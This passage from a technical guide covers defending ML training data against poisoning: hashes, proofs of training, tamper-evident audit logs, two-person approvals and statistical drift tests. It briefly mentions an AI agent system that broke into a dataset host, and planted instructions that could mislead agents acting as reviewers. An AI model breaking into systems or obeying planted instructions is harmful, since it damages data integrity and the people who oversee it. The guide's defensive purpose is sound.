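For datasets of a petabyte (a million gigabytes) or more, they suggest hashing and signing only a sample, which makes the check much weaker. If the company hashed a random 1% of its records, it would miss a single altered record 99% of the time and a set of 50 altered records about 60% of the time. An attacker who knew which records were in the sample could avoid them. Full hashing may be practical even at that size. If one processor core hashes a gigabyte per second, 100 cores need less than three hours for a petabyte, provided the storage can deliver the data that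 fast. Signing adds almost no time, because the signature covers only the root.

### Proving which data a model learned from

A signed declaration that a model was trained on a particular dataset requires trusting the developer. Cryptographers are working on stronger evidence, called zero-knowledge proofs of training. The developer publishes commitments, which are values that fix the dataset and the model without revealing them, and then proves that running a stated training method on that dataset produces that model.

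*ZKBoost* (2026) describes a system that produces such proofs for XGBoost, a decision-tree method. By its definition, an honest developer can always produce a valid proof, and anyone who produces one must know a dataset that matches the commitment and yields the model. The proof reveals nothing else about the dataset or the model. Like a matching hash, it does not show that the data is harmless.

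Once the commitments exist, an auditor can also ask questions about the hidden data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes a system called ZkAudit in which the auditor chooses a calculation and the developer returns the answer with a proof. The payment company could prove how many of its records came from one merchant without showing the records themselves.

The main obstacle is the time it takes to produce the proof. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) needed 15 minutes to prove each training step of an image classifier with 10 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), with 16 examples per step. At that rate, a single pass through 1,000,000 examples would take 62,500 steps and about 650 days. Checking the finished proof takes 130 milliseconds, however long the training was.

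*zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) reports less than a second per step for an eight-layer network that also has 10 million parameters. The two times are not directly comparable because the networks differ and Abbaszadeh and colleagues also merge the proofs of all steps into one proof of constant size.

Published running times also depend on what researchers count. The first practical system, from Garg and colleagues in 2023, handled only logistic regression, a simple statistical model. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, quote 72 seconds for one pass through about 262,000 examples, but note that this excludes a preparation phase of unknown length. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, list more than an hour for the commitment and ten minutes for the proof, for a model with about 1,000 parameters.

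For language models, Akgül and colleagues reduce the task by proving only fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. They use a method called LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small added set. They report 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step, depending on the size of that set, and less than 200 milliseconds to check the final proof. At 16.8 seconds per step, 10,000 steps would take about 47 hours. These results need independent confirmation. In their preprint, they do not name the model or give its size, and they base their timings on 10,000 steps per pass through the data, although their main training set of 200,000 examples, at 64 per step, needs only 3,125.

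Liang and colleagues consider it impractical to prove every training step of a large language model with current techniques. Instead, the developer commits to the finished model, an auditor then picks test texts, and the developer proves how well the model predicts them. For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, Liang and colleagues estimate 41 to 59 seconds per proof by adding up measurements of the separate operations. The paper's title refers to a "proof of training", but the proof does not cover the training data, so anyone buying a model with such a certificate should ask exactly what it proves.

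Repeating the training often takes less computation than proving it. In the method of Srivastava and colleagues, an auditor runs the training again and compares the results. Different processors round numbers slightly differently, and over many steps these differences can grow until two honest runs produce different models. The method controls for this, with each step taking 11 seconds in training and 13.5 seconds in the audit. However, the auditor has to see the data and needs about as much computing power as the developer.

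That is a reasonable trade-off for the payment company, which already trusts some of its own staff with the records. A second team can retrain the classifier from the pinned data, code and seed, using the same type of hardware and settings that make the calculation repeatable. It can then compare the hashes of the two models.

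## Logging who reads and changes the data

When a hash check fails, the payment company learns that a file has changed, but it still has to find out who changed it. It also needs to know who made each approved change, because a harmful edit that somebody signs passes every hash check. The company can find both answers in the audit log, which records who read or changed what, and when.

### What an entry should contain

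AWS's *MLSEC04-BP03 Protect against data poisoning threats*, a page of guidance from Amazon's cloud division, tells teams to record who changed the training data, what they changed and when. An investigator usually needs more. If 50 labels turn out to be wrong and the entry reads only "engineer 7 updated the label file on Tuesday", nobody can tell which labels changed or whether anyone had asked for it. The payment company therefore records seven fields:

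| Field | Example | Use in an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Correction job, started by engineer 7 | Separates the program that made the change from the person behind it |
| Action | Relabel 50 records from fraud to legitimate | Shows what the person or program set out to do |
| Version before | Hash of the old manifest | Identifies the data to restore |
| Version after | Hash of the new manifest | Allows a record-by-record comparison with the old version |
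| Code version | Hash of the correction script | Leads to other changes made with the same script |
| Approval | Request 118, signed by engineer 12 | Shows who agreed to the change |
| Time | 3 March, 14:05:22 UTC | Puts events in order |

The entry refers to dataset versions by hash and leaves out the payments. Cardholders' data copied into the log would be hard to erase later, because the company deliberately makes the log difficult to change.

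The storage service should supply the identity and time in each log entry, because anyone who controlled the correction job could make it report a false name. Cloud providers do this in their standard logs. Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview* describes one field for the caller's identity and another for the network address, but both can be incomplete. For calls between Google's own services, the address field may contain only the word "private". If an employee tries to read a file without permission, Google may remove their email address from the entry, so the company could see the attempt but not who made it.

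A storage service has no information about dataset versions or approvals, so the pipeline records them in its own log. The company then matches this log with the storage service's log by file name and time. It also gives each engineer a separate account, because an entry for a shared "data-team" account could refer to any of its users.

### Reads, and the logs that are off by default

Reads are worth logging for three reasons. Someone who copies the dataset has stolen cardholders' data, even if they change nothing. They have also learned what ordinary payments look like, which helps them make false records that pass the statistical checks. Finally, the training job's own reads show which files it loaded, even if its configuration specified others.

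After an AI agent system broke into part of its infrastructure, the dataset host Hugging Face reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets but no evidence of tampering with public ones (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). Such a finding is less reassuring if a host's logs did not cover every write.

Many cloud customers have no log of who reads or changes individual files, because they have to switch that logging on. Amazon's audit service, CloudTrail, records management events by default, such as the creation of a storage area. AWS's *Logging data events* explains that reading, writing or deleting an individual file is a data event, which CloudTrail doesn't record unless the customer turns this on and pays extra. With the default settings, an intruder could overwrite a training data file without producing a CloudTrail entry.

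Google Cloud likewise turns off Data Access logs by default for every service except BigQuery, its database for large-scale analysis, because the logs can be very large. These logs cover changes to customers' data as well as reads. Even when turned on, they don't record access to files that are open to the public, so if an engineer makes the training store public by mistake, later access to it goes unlogged. A separate log, which customers cannot turn off, records the change of permissions, and the company should set an alert for it.

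The cost of logging depends on how many files the company has, because each read adds a log entry. The manifest program and the training job each read all 100 batch files once a week, which produces about 200 entries a week, or 10,400 a year. If each of the 1,000,000 records were a separate file, as in many image datasets, the same work would produce 2,000,000 entries a week.

Customers can limit log volume by choosing which buckets and operations to record. AWS's *Log data events for S3 buckets with sensitive data* recommends logging data events for any bucket with sensitive or business-critical files. The payment company logs all reads and writes in its quarantine area and training store and skips buckets that hold files such as marketing images. To confirm that the settings work, an engineer reads and overwrites a harmless test file, then checks the log for both entries.

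### Separate accounts and write-once storage

An intruder with administrator rights over the training store will try to delete the log entries that show the intrusion. The cheapest protection is to send the log to a separate cloud account that other people administer. The pipeline can add entries there, but the data engineers can't edit or delete them. However, one of the log account's administrators might be dishonest or have their password stolen.

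Write-once storage can also restrict administrators. Amazon calls this feature Object Lock in its S3 storage service, and AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes two modes. In governance mode, most users cannot delete a locked file or shorten its retention period, but anyone with a special bypass permission can. They may do so by accident, because Amazon's web console sends the bypass instruction by default. In compliance mode, no user can delete the file before the retention period ends, not even the account's root user, who otherwise has full rights. The only way to delete it sooner is to delete the whole Amazon account.

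Compliance mode suits audit logs better, but if someone types ten years instead of two, the company has to pay to store the files for ten years. AWS suggests trying out retention settings in governance mode first. At the payment company, the period should exceed the 100 weeks that a record stays in the training set, since investigators may have questions about a model for years after its last training run. If an investigation needs files beyond that date, the company can place them under an Object Lock legal hold. A legal hold has no end date, but any user with the right permission can lift it.

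Neither mode stops someone from storing a new file under the same name. S3 keeps the locked original as an older version and shows the new file as the current one. An ordinary delete command also appears to succeed, because S3 hides the file behind a marker without removing it. An investigator who opens only the current versions could therefore read a forged log, or find none, while the real one is still in storage. Investigators should list all versions of each file.

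With locked storage, an outside auditor also has to take the company's word that the lock was in place from the start. If the log uses hashes, the auditor can check them.

### A three-entry hash chain

In a hash chain, the hash of each entry also covers the hash of the entry before it. Here is a chain for three days at the payment company, with invented hashes shortened to four characters:

| Entry | Text | What the program hashes | Result |
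|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monday: import job adds a batch | Entry 1 | 4f2a |
| 2 | Tuesday: engineer 7 relabels 50 records | 4f2a and entry 2 | 91c3 |
| 3 | Wednesday: training job reads the new version | 91c3 and entry 3 | d70e |

Suppose engineer 7 changes entry 2 so that it blames engineer 12. Anyone who hashes 4f2a with the edited entry gets b865, but the log still contains 91c3, so the edit is detectable. If the engineer also replaces 91c3 with b865, entry 2 passes this check but entry 3 fails, because hashing b865 with the unchanged text of entry 3 gives 2e47 instead of d70e.

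The engineer then replaces d70e with 2e47, and the whole chain matches again. A longer chain would add little protection, since a laptop can recompute millions of hashes in seconds. The engineer could also delete entry 3, because entries 1 and 2 form a valid chain by themselves.

Both tricks fail if an auditor outside the company received the value d70e on Wednesday. The rewritten chain ends in 2e47 and the shortened one in 91c3, so neither matches the auditor's copy. One stored hash protects every entry up to that point, but no later ones. If the company sends the latest hash once a week, an insider has up to a week to change the data and rewrite the log before anyone outside holds evidence of the original. Sending it every hour cuts that to an hour.

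### CloudTrail's signed digests

Amazon uses the same technique for whole log files. AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity* describes a "digest file" that CloudTrail delivers every hour, containing the hash of each log file from that hour. CloudTrail signs each digest. According to AWS's *Custom implementations of CloudTrail log file integrity validation*, the signature covers the digest's end time, storage location and hash, as well as the previous digest's signature. Because Amazon holds the private key, the payment company's administrators cannot rebuild the chain after an edit. They could still delete the newest digests without breaking the chain, because no later digest refers to them yet. However, AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure* explains that CloudTrail produces a digest even for an hour with no activity, so a missing digest is a warning that someone may have deleted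 it.

Log file integrity validation is on by default for new logs created in the web console, but AWS's *Enabling log file integrity validation for CloudTrail* gives a separate option for the command line. Turning it on only produces the digests, so somebody still has to check them, for example with Amazon's validate-logs command. According to AWS, the command starts with the newest digest in the chosen period, verifies its signature, hashes the log files listed in it, and works backwards through the chain. It then reports any altered or missing files and any period it could not verify.

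Three details affect how the company should use the command:

- It checks only the log files that the digests list. If an intruder adds a forged log file to the bucket, the command raises no error. Staff have to ask for the detailed output, which lists every verified file, and treat any other file as suspect.
- It works only on files in their original location. The company should have CloudTrail deliver straight to the separate log account, because the command cannot check copies that someone moves there later.
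- CloudTrail puts the digests in the same bucket as the logs, though in a different folder, so the company has to lock both.

AWS notes that wrong bucket permissions or a service failure can delay digests, so the chain may look broken until they arrive, even if nobody has attacked it. But if someone turns validation off for eight days, CloudTrail never creates digests for that period, and an insider could edit the log files from those days without breaking any chain. The company should therefore raise an alarm at any instruction to stop logging or validation.

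### Merkle-tree logs

A long hash chain is slow to audit because an auditor has to work through every link after an old entry to confirm that it belongs to the chain behind today's hash. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) proposed building a Merkle tree over the log instead, as the payment company does for its dataset versions. For a log of 80 million events, they estimate that a hash chain might need 800 megabytes to prove that one event is present, while their prototype needed 3 kilobytes.

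This inclusion proof works exactly as it does for a payment record. A log also grows, so the auditor needs a second kind of proof, a consistency proof, which establishes that today's log contains all of last week's entries, unchanged and in the same order. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, work through a tree with seven entries that fits the example above. Suppose the payment company's log had three entries on Wednesday and has seven on Friday, and the auditor has kept Wednesday's root. The company sends Friday's root and four hashes:

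- A, which covers entries 1 and 2
- B, which covers entry 3
- C, which covers entry 4
- D, which covers entries 5 to 7

The auditor combines A with B, and the result must equal Wednesday's root. The auditor then combines B with C, A with that result, and the new result with D, which must give Friday's root. Since both calculations use A and B, the first three entries must be the same in both logs. If engineer 7 had rewritten entry 2 on Thursday, A would be different and the two calculations could not both match their roots. The auditor does not need to read any entries. By Laurie and colleagues' limit, checking a log of 1,000,000 entries takes at most 21 hashes, or 672 bytes with SHA-256.

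Certificate Transparency, the system they describe, keeps public logs of the certificates that browsers use to verify websites. A website's owner can search the logs for certificates issued to impostors and have them cancelled, although the logs cannot prevent certificate authorities from issuing them. The designers also want browsers to reject any certificate missing from the logs, which would force the authorities to log everything they issue. The payment company can adopt the same rule by having its training job require an inclusion proof for each dataset version before loading it, so that nobody can train on a version without leaving an entry in the log.

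These proofs protect the log only if somebody asks for them. Crosby and Wallach point out that an operator who knows nobody will audit an entry can alter it undetected. In their design, whoever adds an entry immediately passes the new root to the auditors, at least one of whom must be honest. The auditors also have to compare roots, because a dishonest operator could keep two logs and show them to different auditors. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in Certificate Transparency and conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party, because the remedies were still in development.

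The payment company can probably do without a Merkle-tree log. At 500 bytes per entry, a year of reads takes up about 5 megabytes, and an auditor can recompute a hash chain of that size almost instantly. The tree becomes worthwhile if the log has many millions of entries, or if outsiders must check it without seeing what it contains. The tree is also fast enough, since the 2009 prototype handled 1,750 events per second on one processor core. Companies that want such a log can use Trillian, an existing program described in transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures*.

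### Approvals, alerts and reconciliation

A tamper-evident log preserves the evidence of a bad change, but the company also wants to notice the change before the next training run. That is much easier if there are few legitimate ways to change the data. The payment company gives write access to a single service account and requires two people for every manual correction:

1. An engineer files a request with the reason for the change and the number of records it should affect.
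2. A program builds the proposed version in a separate area and lists every difference from the current one.
3. A second person reviews the differences and signs the hash of the proposed version.
4. The service account verifies both people's signatures, publishes the version and logs the request number.

The reviewer has to sign the hash, because a signature on a description such as "correct contractor 31's labels" would still be valid if the requester added 50 other changes afterwards. OWASP similarly recommends separate author, reviewer and deployer roles for the data and settings that shape AI agents. Separating the requester from the reviewer also serves NSA's aim for its signed record of changes, that no single party can manipulate the data undetected.

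Nobody can review 10,000 new payments a week by hand, so for the regular batch the second signer confirms only that the quarantine checks ran and passed. Manual corrections are few enough to read one by one, which is worth doing because they change labels the company has already approved.

With these rules in place, the alerts can be simple. An alert is triggered when any account other than the service account writes to the training store, or when the service account writes without a request number. The company also sets alerts for changes to permissions, retention locks or logging, and for anyone who reads an unusually large part of the dataset. Activity outside office hours, which OWASP gives as an example of what to look for, is by itself a weak signal at a company whose import jobs run at night, and an insider can avoid it by working during office hours.

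Reconciliation catches changes that trigger no alert. Before each training run, a program compares the new dataset version with the previous one and matches every difference to an approved request. Suppose it finds 10,000 records added, 10,000 removed and 62 labels changed. The week's approved requests cover the regular batch of additions and removals and a correction of 12 labels, which leaves 50 label changes that nobody approved. The program finds these even if the write was never logged, because it compares the data directly. It should also report approved requests that led to no change, since a job may have failed or somebody may have reversed the correction. Someone outside the data team should run the program and take the previous version's hash from a copy that the data engineers cannot alter.

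### Changes made by AI agents

An AI agent that repairs import jobs or corrects labels needs its own account. If it uses an engineer's password, its edits appear in the log under that engineer's name, and an investigator cannot tell who made them. Each log entry should identify the agent, the model version, the task and the person who started it. The entry should also include a hash of the agent's configuration, because anyone who can edit the agent's instructions can change what it does to the data. OWASP recommends version control and restricted access for these configuration files, and a check at run time that they match the approved version.

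Cloud logs can record much of this activity, but again the customer may have to turn on logging. AWS lists the agents, code interpreters and browser tools of Amazon's AI service Bedrock among the sources of data events, which are not logged by default. Google Cloud has a separate logging setting for calls through its MCP servers, which give AI agents access to its services. A company that logs only its storage could therefore see that an agent changed a file but miss the steps that led to the change.

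Agents can also weaken the two-person rule. An agent can file more requests in an hour than a reviewer can read in a day, and a tired reviewer will start to approve them unread. The payment company can cap the number of records an agent may change per request and per week. It can also bar agents from giving the second signature, because if two agents run on the same model, a planted instruction that misleads one may well mislead the other.

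### Changes that a log records as normal or misses

If engineer 7 files a request to relabel 50 fraudulent payments, gives a plausible reason and gets a signature from a careless colleague, the log contains a complete and correct record of an approved change. No alert goes off, and reconciliation finds a matching request. The log will help the company trace the damage, but only after something else reveals that the labels are wrong.

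Other changes leave no entry because they bypass the service that writes the log. An administrator might restore an old backup over the current files, attach the storage disk to another machine, or alter the training job's working copy after the last logged read. The company can find such changes only by checking the data itself, through reconciliation and the hash check immediately before training.

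An entry can also be false from the start. Crosby and Wallach accept that a malicious client could insert garbage into their log, which would then preserve it like any true entry. An intruder who controls the correction job can make it report 12 changed labels when it changed 62. A company that keeps only the job's log would believe the false figure. The payment company can check the figure against the storage service's log, which is produced separately, and against the actual difference between the two versions.

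Finally, the company has to assign someone to read the alerts and run the checks on a schedule. If nobody looks until customers complain, poisoned records may already have gone into dozens of weekly models.

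## Testing whether new data differs from what is expected

A batch from an approved merchant can have a valid signature and a complete log entry and still contain distances in the wrong unit. To find such errors, the payment company has to examine the values themselves. While a batch is in quarantine, a program first checks each record against fixed rules. It then compares the whole batch with reference data, in this case 10,000 earlier records.

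### Schema checks

A schema is a list of rules about a dataset's fields. The payment company's schema might include these:

- The amount is a number above 0 and no higher than 50,000 dollars.
- The hour is a whole number from 0 to 23.
- The distance between shop and home is between 0 and 12,500 miles, about half the Earth's circumference.
- The label is either "fraudulent" or "legitimate".
- No field is empty, and no payment number appears twice.
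- The batch contains exactly 10,000 records.

Without such rules, a small fault in the data can affect a model. Colyer, in *Putting Machine Learning into Production Systems*, retells an example from Google based on a real outage. A program that fetched data began to fail for some records and returned the error code -1 instead of the true value. The field accepted any whole number, so -1 passed as ordinary data. The model retrained daily on the previous day's records and soon learned the false value. If the field should never be negative, setting its minimum to 0 would stop the first bad batch.

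*Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) describes the system that Google built to catch such faults. Hundreds of Google's product teams use it to check several petabytes of data a day. *TensorFlow Data Validation* (Caveness, Zinkevich and colleagues, 2020) presents an open-source version.

According to Colyer, the system drafts the first schema from existing data, and engineers then correct it. When a batch contains an unknown value, such as a new merchant category, the system suggests adding it to the permitted list. This saves work, but a schema drafted from poisoned data will permit the poisoned values, and a busy engineer may accept a suggestion without reading it. Google expects teams to review and version their schemas like source code. The payment company should apply its two-person rule to schema changes too, because anyone who can widen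 a range can let bad records through.

Google's system also compares training records with the data that the live model received. The payment company can do the same by matching payment numbers. If the classifier received a payment amount of 400 dollars but the training record shows 40, something changed the amount in between. Unlike the statistical tests below, this comparison finds single altered records.

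The schema can also help test the training code. Google's system generates random records that obey the schema and feeds them to the code. If the code takes the logarithm of an amount and the schema permits an amount of 0, the test exposes the conflict before real data does. Colyer reports that 6% of these test runs found an error.

Amazon's equivalent is an open-source library called Deequ. The 2018 paper *Deequ*, by Schelter, Grafberger and colleagues, illustrates it with a model that predicts clicks on film trailers. One rule requires every trailer to last between 30 and 300 seconds. This catches a switch from seconds to milliseconds, and missing durations that a program has filled in with 0. Other rules limit the genres to those in the training data and cap the number of different films. If the data breaks a rule, the pipeline can abort or quarantine the data and notify an engineer.

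A range check catches only values outside the range. If a supplier switches from miles to kilometres, nearly every record still passes. The company can detect that change only by comparing many records at once.

For categories, Google's system finds the value whose share of the records changed most and raises an alert if the change exceeds a limit, such as one percentage point. Google's teams had struggled to set limits for more abstract measures. The alert also identifies the value to investigate, which in the outage would have been -1. The method suits merchant categories but not exact payment amounts, because most amounts are rare.

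### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance compares the values of one numerical feature in two sets of records. For any amount x, let F_old(x) be the share of reference payments of x dollars or less, and F_new(x) the same share in the new batch. The KS distance is the largest gap between the two shares:

D = maximum over all x of |F_new(x) − F_old(x)|

If 50% of the old payments and 53% of the new ones are for 40 dollars or less, the gap at 40 dollars is 0.03. The program calculates the gap at every amount in the data and reports the largest.

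Two random samples of payments differ slightly even if nothing has changed, so the company needs a threshold. With n new records and m reference records, 5% of harmless comparisons give a distance above approximately

1.36 × √(1/n + 1/m)

With 10,000 records on each side, the threshold is 0.019. The constant 1.36 applies to a 5% false alarm rate. For any other rate α, the constant is √(ln(2/α)/2), where ln is the natural logarithm.

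Suppose the distances follow an exponential distribution with an average of 5 miles, so that short trips are common and long ones increasingly rare. The switch from miles to kilometres then produces a KS distance of about 0.17, nine times the threshold.

The KS distance applies only to values that have an order. Merchant categories have none, so the company can use the chi-squared test for them. For each category, the program subtracts the count expected without a change from the observed count, squares the difference and divides by the expected count. It then adds the results and compares the total with a threshold that depends on the number of categories.

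### Twenty features and one alarm

The company tests 20 numerical features each week. If each test has a 5% false alarm rate and the features are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95^20 = 0.64

The company would investigate a harmless batch in about 33 weeks of the year, and its staff would soon stop taking the alarms seriously.

The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false alarm rate by the number of tests. Each feature then gets a rate of 0.05/20, or 0.25%, and the KS threshold rises from 0.019 to about 0.026. The chance of any false alarm in a week falls to just under 5%, or two or three false alarms a year, but the company no longer detects changes between 0.019 and 0.026.

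Real features are rarely independent. For example, payments far from home may tend to be larger. The 64% figure is therefore only a guide, but the correction keeps the overall rate at or below 5% no matter how the features are related.

*Unfolding Data Quality Dimensions in Practice* (2025), a survey of data-quality software, describes some tools that instead count how many features changed. The company could keep the threshold of 0.019 and raise an alarm only if at least four of the 20 features exceed it. If the features are independent, chance alone would trigger this alarm in 1.6% of weeks. But the rule would miss the switch to kilometres, which affects only one feature.

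### The population stability index

Banks commonly use a different measure, the population stability index (PSI), to check whether today's loan applicants resemble those on whom they built a credit model. The program divides a feature's range into bins, often ten bins that each hold a tenth of the reference records. If q_i is the share of reference records in bin i and p_i the share of new records, then

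PSI = sum over all bins of (p_i − q_i) × ln(p_i/q_i)

Suppose the company uses only two bins, one for payments up to 40 dollars and one for larger payments. The reference shares are 50% and 50%, and the new shares are 60% and 40%. The first bin contributes 0.1 × ln(1.2), or 0.018, and the second contributes −0.1 × ln(0.8), or 0.022. The PSI is their sum, 0.04.

du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, cite the customary interpretation. A PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, values up to 0.25 mean a small change, and anything higher means a substantial one. Other guides, such as Minitab's *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)*, treat 0.2 as a severe change. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, objects that analysts use these levels without reference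 to how often they cause false alarms or miss real changes.

Both error rates depend on the number of records. If the differences are small, ln(p_i/q_i) is close to (p_i − q_i)/q_i, so each bin contributes about (p_i − q_i)²/q_i. For two random samples from the same source, the average of (p_i − q_i)² is q_i(1 − q_i)(1/n + 1/m). Dividing by q_i and adding up the B bins gives the average PSI when nothing has changed:

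expected PSI ≈ (B − 1) × (1/n + 1/m)

*Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation* (2022) shows that PSI divided by (1/n + 1/m) approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom, for which standard tables exist. With ten bins, about 5% of harmless batches have a PSI above 16.9 × (1/n + 1/m). The table shows results for one feature at three sample sizes.

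| New records | Reference records | Expected PSI with no change | PSI threshold for 5% false alarms | KS threshold for 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Very many | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.018 | 0.034 | 0.061 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.0018 | 0.0034 | 0.019 |

With 50 new records, an alarm level of 0.2 is barely above the average PSI for harmless data, and about a third of harmless batches exceed it. With 10,000 records in each dataset, the same level is more than 100 times the average. One of the ten bins could then grow from 10% to 26% of all payments without triggering an alarm, if the other nine shrank equally. The company would also miss the switch to kilometres, which gives a PSI of about 0.19 for the exponentially distributed distances above.

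Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, demonstrated the problem with small batches in a simulation that drew a random batch each simulated day from an unchanged public dataset on incomes. With ten bins and an alarm level of 0.2, PSI raised false alarms on all 30 days when batches had 50 records. The average was 29 days at 100 records, 12.2 at 150 and 1.6 at 200, and there were no false alarms at 300 or more. The formula predicts only about seven days at 100 records and less than one at 150, even if an alarm on any of the dataset's 14 features counts. A company with small batches should therefore measure the false alarm rate on its own data rather than rely on Singh's suggested minimum of 200 records.

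Small batches can also make PSI infinite, as du Pisanie and colleagues point out, because this happens if a bin is empty in either dataset. With 50 records and ten equal bins, it happens in about 5% of harmless batches. Analysts often avoid it by adding a tiny number to each share, but the result then depends on the number they chose, so merging small bins is safer.

### Simulating a threshold

du Pisanie and colleagues describe how to find a threshold for PSI, or for almost any other measure, without a formula:

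1. Draw a random batch of the usual size from the reference proportions.
2. Calculate the measure for that batch.
3. Repeat this many times, for example 10,000.
4. Sort the results and use the value that only 5% of them exceed.

The procedure treats the reference proportions as exact. That suits a bank with a very large reference dataset, but the payment company's reference data has only 10,000 records and contains random variation. If the company ignored this, it would set the PSI threshold at 0.0017 instead of 0.0034, and nearly half of harmless batches would exceed it. Its simulation should therefore draw two random batches each time and compare them with each other.

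### Detectable changes that may not matter

With enough records, a test will detect changes too small to matter. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a bank whose customers go from 50% male to 50.5% male, with 100,000 records before and after. Again treating the earlier 50% as exact, they calculate that a difference this large would arise by chance only 0.15% of the time. If both samples can vary, the probability is about 2.5%, which is still significant at the 5% level.

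They recommend measuring the size of the change separately. One measure they suggest is the overlap, which the program calculates by adding up the smaller of the two shares in each bin. In the bank's case, the overlap is 50% + 49.5%, or 99.5%, so a manager without statistical training can see that little has changed.

The Wasserstein distance also measures the size of a difference. It is the average distance the values in one dataset would have to move to match the other. For the switch to kilometres it is about 3, because the average recorded distance rises from 5 to 8. *Drift-Based Dataset Stability Benchmark* (2025) notes that the popular monitoring library Evidently offers both KS and Wasserstein, and that Wasserstein is recommended for more than 1,000 records. The company then has to decide how large a distance to accept for each feature.

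A bank that wants to know whether its credit model still fits can reasonably ignore a change of half a percentage point. Ignoring small changes is harder to justify if someone may be manipulating the data, since an attacker may need only a small change and will try to stay below whatever limit the company chooses. The payment company can record every change that exceeds the statistical threshold and reserve its strongest response for large ones.

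### Changes in how features relate

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic and the population stability index (PSI) compare one feature at a time, so they miss changes in the relationship between features. Suppose half of the reference payments are small and close to home, and the other half are large and far away. In the new batch, half are small and far away, and half are large and close to home. Half of the payments are still small and half are still close to home, so both measures are zero for both features.

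Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole records. It uses a kernel, a formula that turns the distance between two records into a similarity between 0 and 1. A common choice is

k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖²/σ)

where ‖a − b‖ is the distance between records a and b, and σ determines how quickly the similarity falls as they move apart. The squared MMD is the average similarity between two old records, plus the average similarity between two new records, minus twice the average similarity between an old record and a new one. If both groups come from the same source, the three averages are nearly equal and the result is close to zero.

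In the example, let 0 stand for small or close and 1 for large or far away, and let σ be 1. The old records are (0, 0) and (1, 1), in equal numbers, and the new ones are (0, 1) and (1, 0). Two old records are identical half the time, with a similarity of 1, and otherwise have a similarity of exp(−2), or 0.135, so their average similarity is 0.568. The same holds for two new records. An old and a new record always differ in exactly one feature, so their similarity is exp(−1), or 0.368. The squared MMD is 0.568 + 0.568 − 2 × 0.368 = 0.40, so the change is visible.

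To find out whether a result could be due to chance, the program runs a permutation test. It mixes the old and new records, divides them at random into two groups and calculates the MMD again. If only ten of 1,000 random divisions give a value at least as high as the original, the probability of getting such a value by chance is about 1%.

Before using MMD, the company has to put all features on a similar scale. Otherwise a difference of 100 dollars will outweigh a difference of ten hours. The calculation is also slow, because 20,000 records form about 200 million pairs.

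The other common method is to train a classifier to separate old records from new ones. The company labels 10,000 reference records "old" and the 10,000 records in the batch "new", trains on half of each group and tests on the rest. If nothing has changed, the classifier will be right about 50% of the time, and its accuracy on the 10,000 test records will exceed 50.8% in only 5% of cases. After the switch to kilometres, a classifier could reach about 59% using the distance feature alone.

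With this method, staff can inspect the records that the classifier most confidently identifies as new. But the classifier will also use trivial differences. If the records include the date or a rising payment number, it will separate the groups almost perfectly even if nothing important has changed. The company has to remove such fields first, and count the classifier as a 21st test when it applies the Bonferroni correction.

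The company should include the label in both methods. If someone relabels fraudulent payments as legitimate, all 20 features stay the same, so a test that excludes the label cannot detect the change. The company should also test fraudulent payments separately. If they make up 1% of the batch, replacing all of them changes a feature's KS distance across the whole batch by no more than about 0.01, which is below the threshold.

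### Turning text and images into numbers

Before testing images or text, a program converts each item into an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers that represents its content. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels already consists of 3,072 numbers, but few of them mean anything individually, and shifting the picture slightly to the left changes most of them although the subject stays the same. Text has no numerical values to test until it is converted.

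A pretrained neural network usually does the conversion. To monitor merchants' descriptions of their goods, the payment company feeds each one into a language model and reads out the numbers that the model calculates internally. Descriptions of running shoes get similar lists of numbers, and a description of a gift card gets a different list. The company can then apply KS to each position in the list, or apply MMD or a classifier to the whole list.

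*Unfolding Data Quality Dimensions in Practice* describes a simpler option, which is to average the embeddings in each dataset and measure the distance between the two averages. This is fast but misses changes that cancel out. For example, if half of the new descriptions move in one direction and half move equally far in the opposite direction, the average does not change.

An embedding discards information, so many different pictures can have the same one. An attacker who knows the embedding model could therefore look for harmful data whose embeddings match those of ordinary data. The company also has to pin the model's version and use that version to calculate the reference embeddings, or a software update will look like a change in the data.

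### Comparisons of the tests

The best-known comparison of methods for detecting such differences is *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018). The researchers took test images from two standard collections, one of handwritten digits and one of small colour photographs. They added noise, rotated or shifted pictures, removed examples of one class, and made changes designed to fool a classifier. The alterations affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the relevant images. The researchers then gave each method between 10 and 10,000 images and counted how often it detected the change.

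The method that worked best overall used an ordinary image classifier, which outputs a probability for every class for each picture. The researchers applied KS to each class's probabilities, with the Bonferroni correction. This method detected 47% of the changes with 100 images, 70% with 1,000 and 79% with 10,000. A company that already has a classifier can therefore use it to monitor new data with little extra work.

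Separate KS tests did about as well as MMD, which surprised the researchers. They ran MMD on no more than 1,000 images because of its computing time. The classifier that separated old from new images needed more data. It detected 21% of the changes with 100 images and 67% with 10,000.

All methods had trouble when only a small share of the images was different. When 10% of the images were altered, the best method detected 25% of the changes with 100 images and 66% with 10,000. In most poisoning attacks, the altered share would be far smaller. Rabanser and colleagues also say they do not offer their approach as a defence against worst-case attacks.

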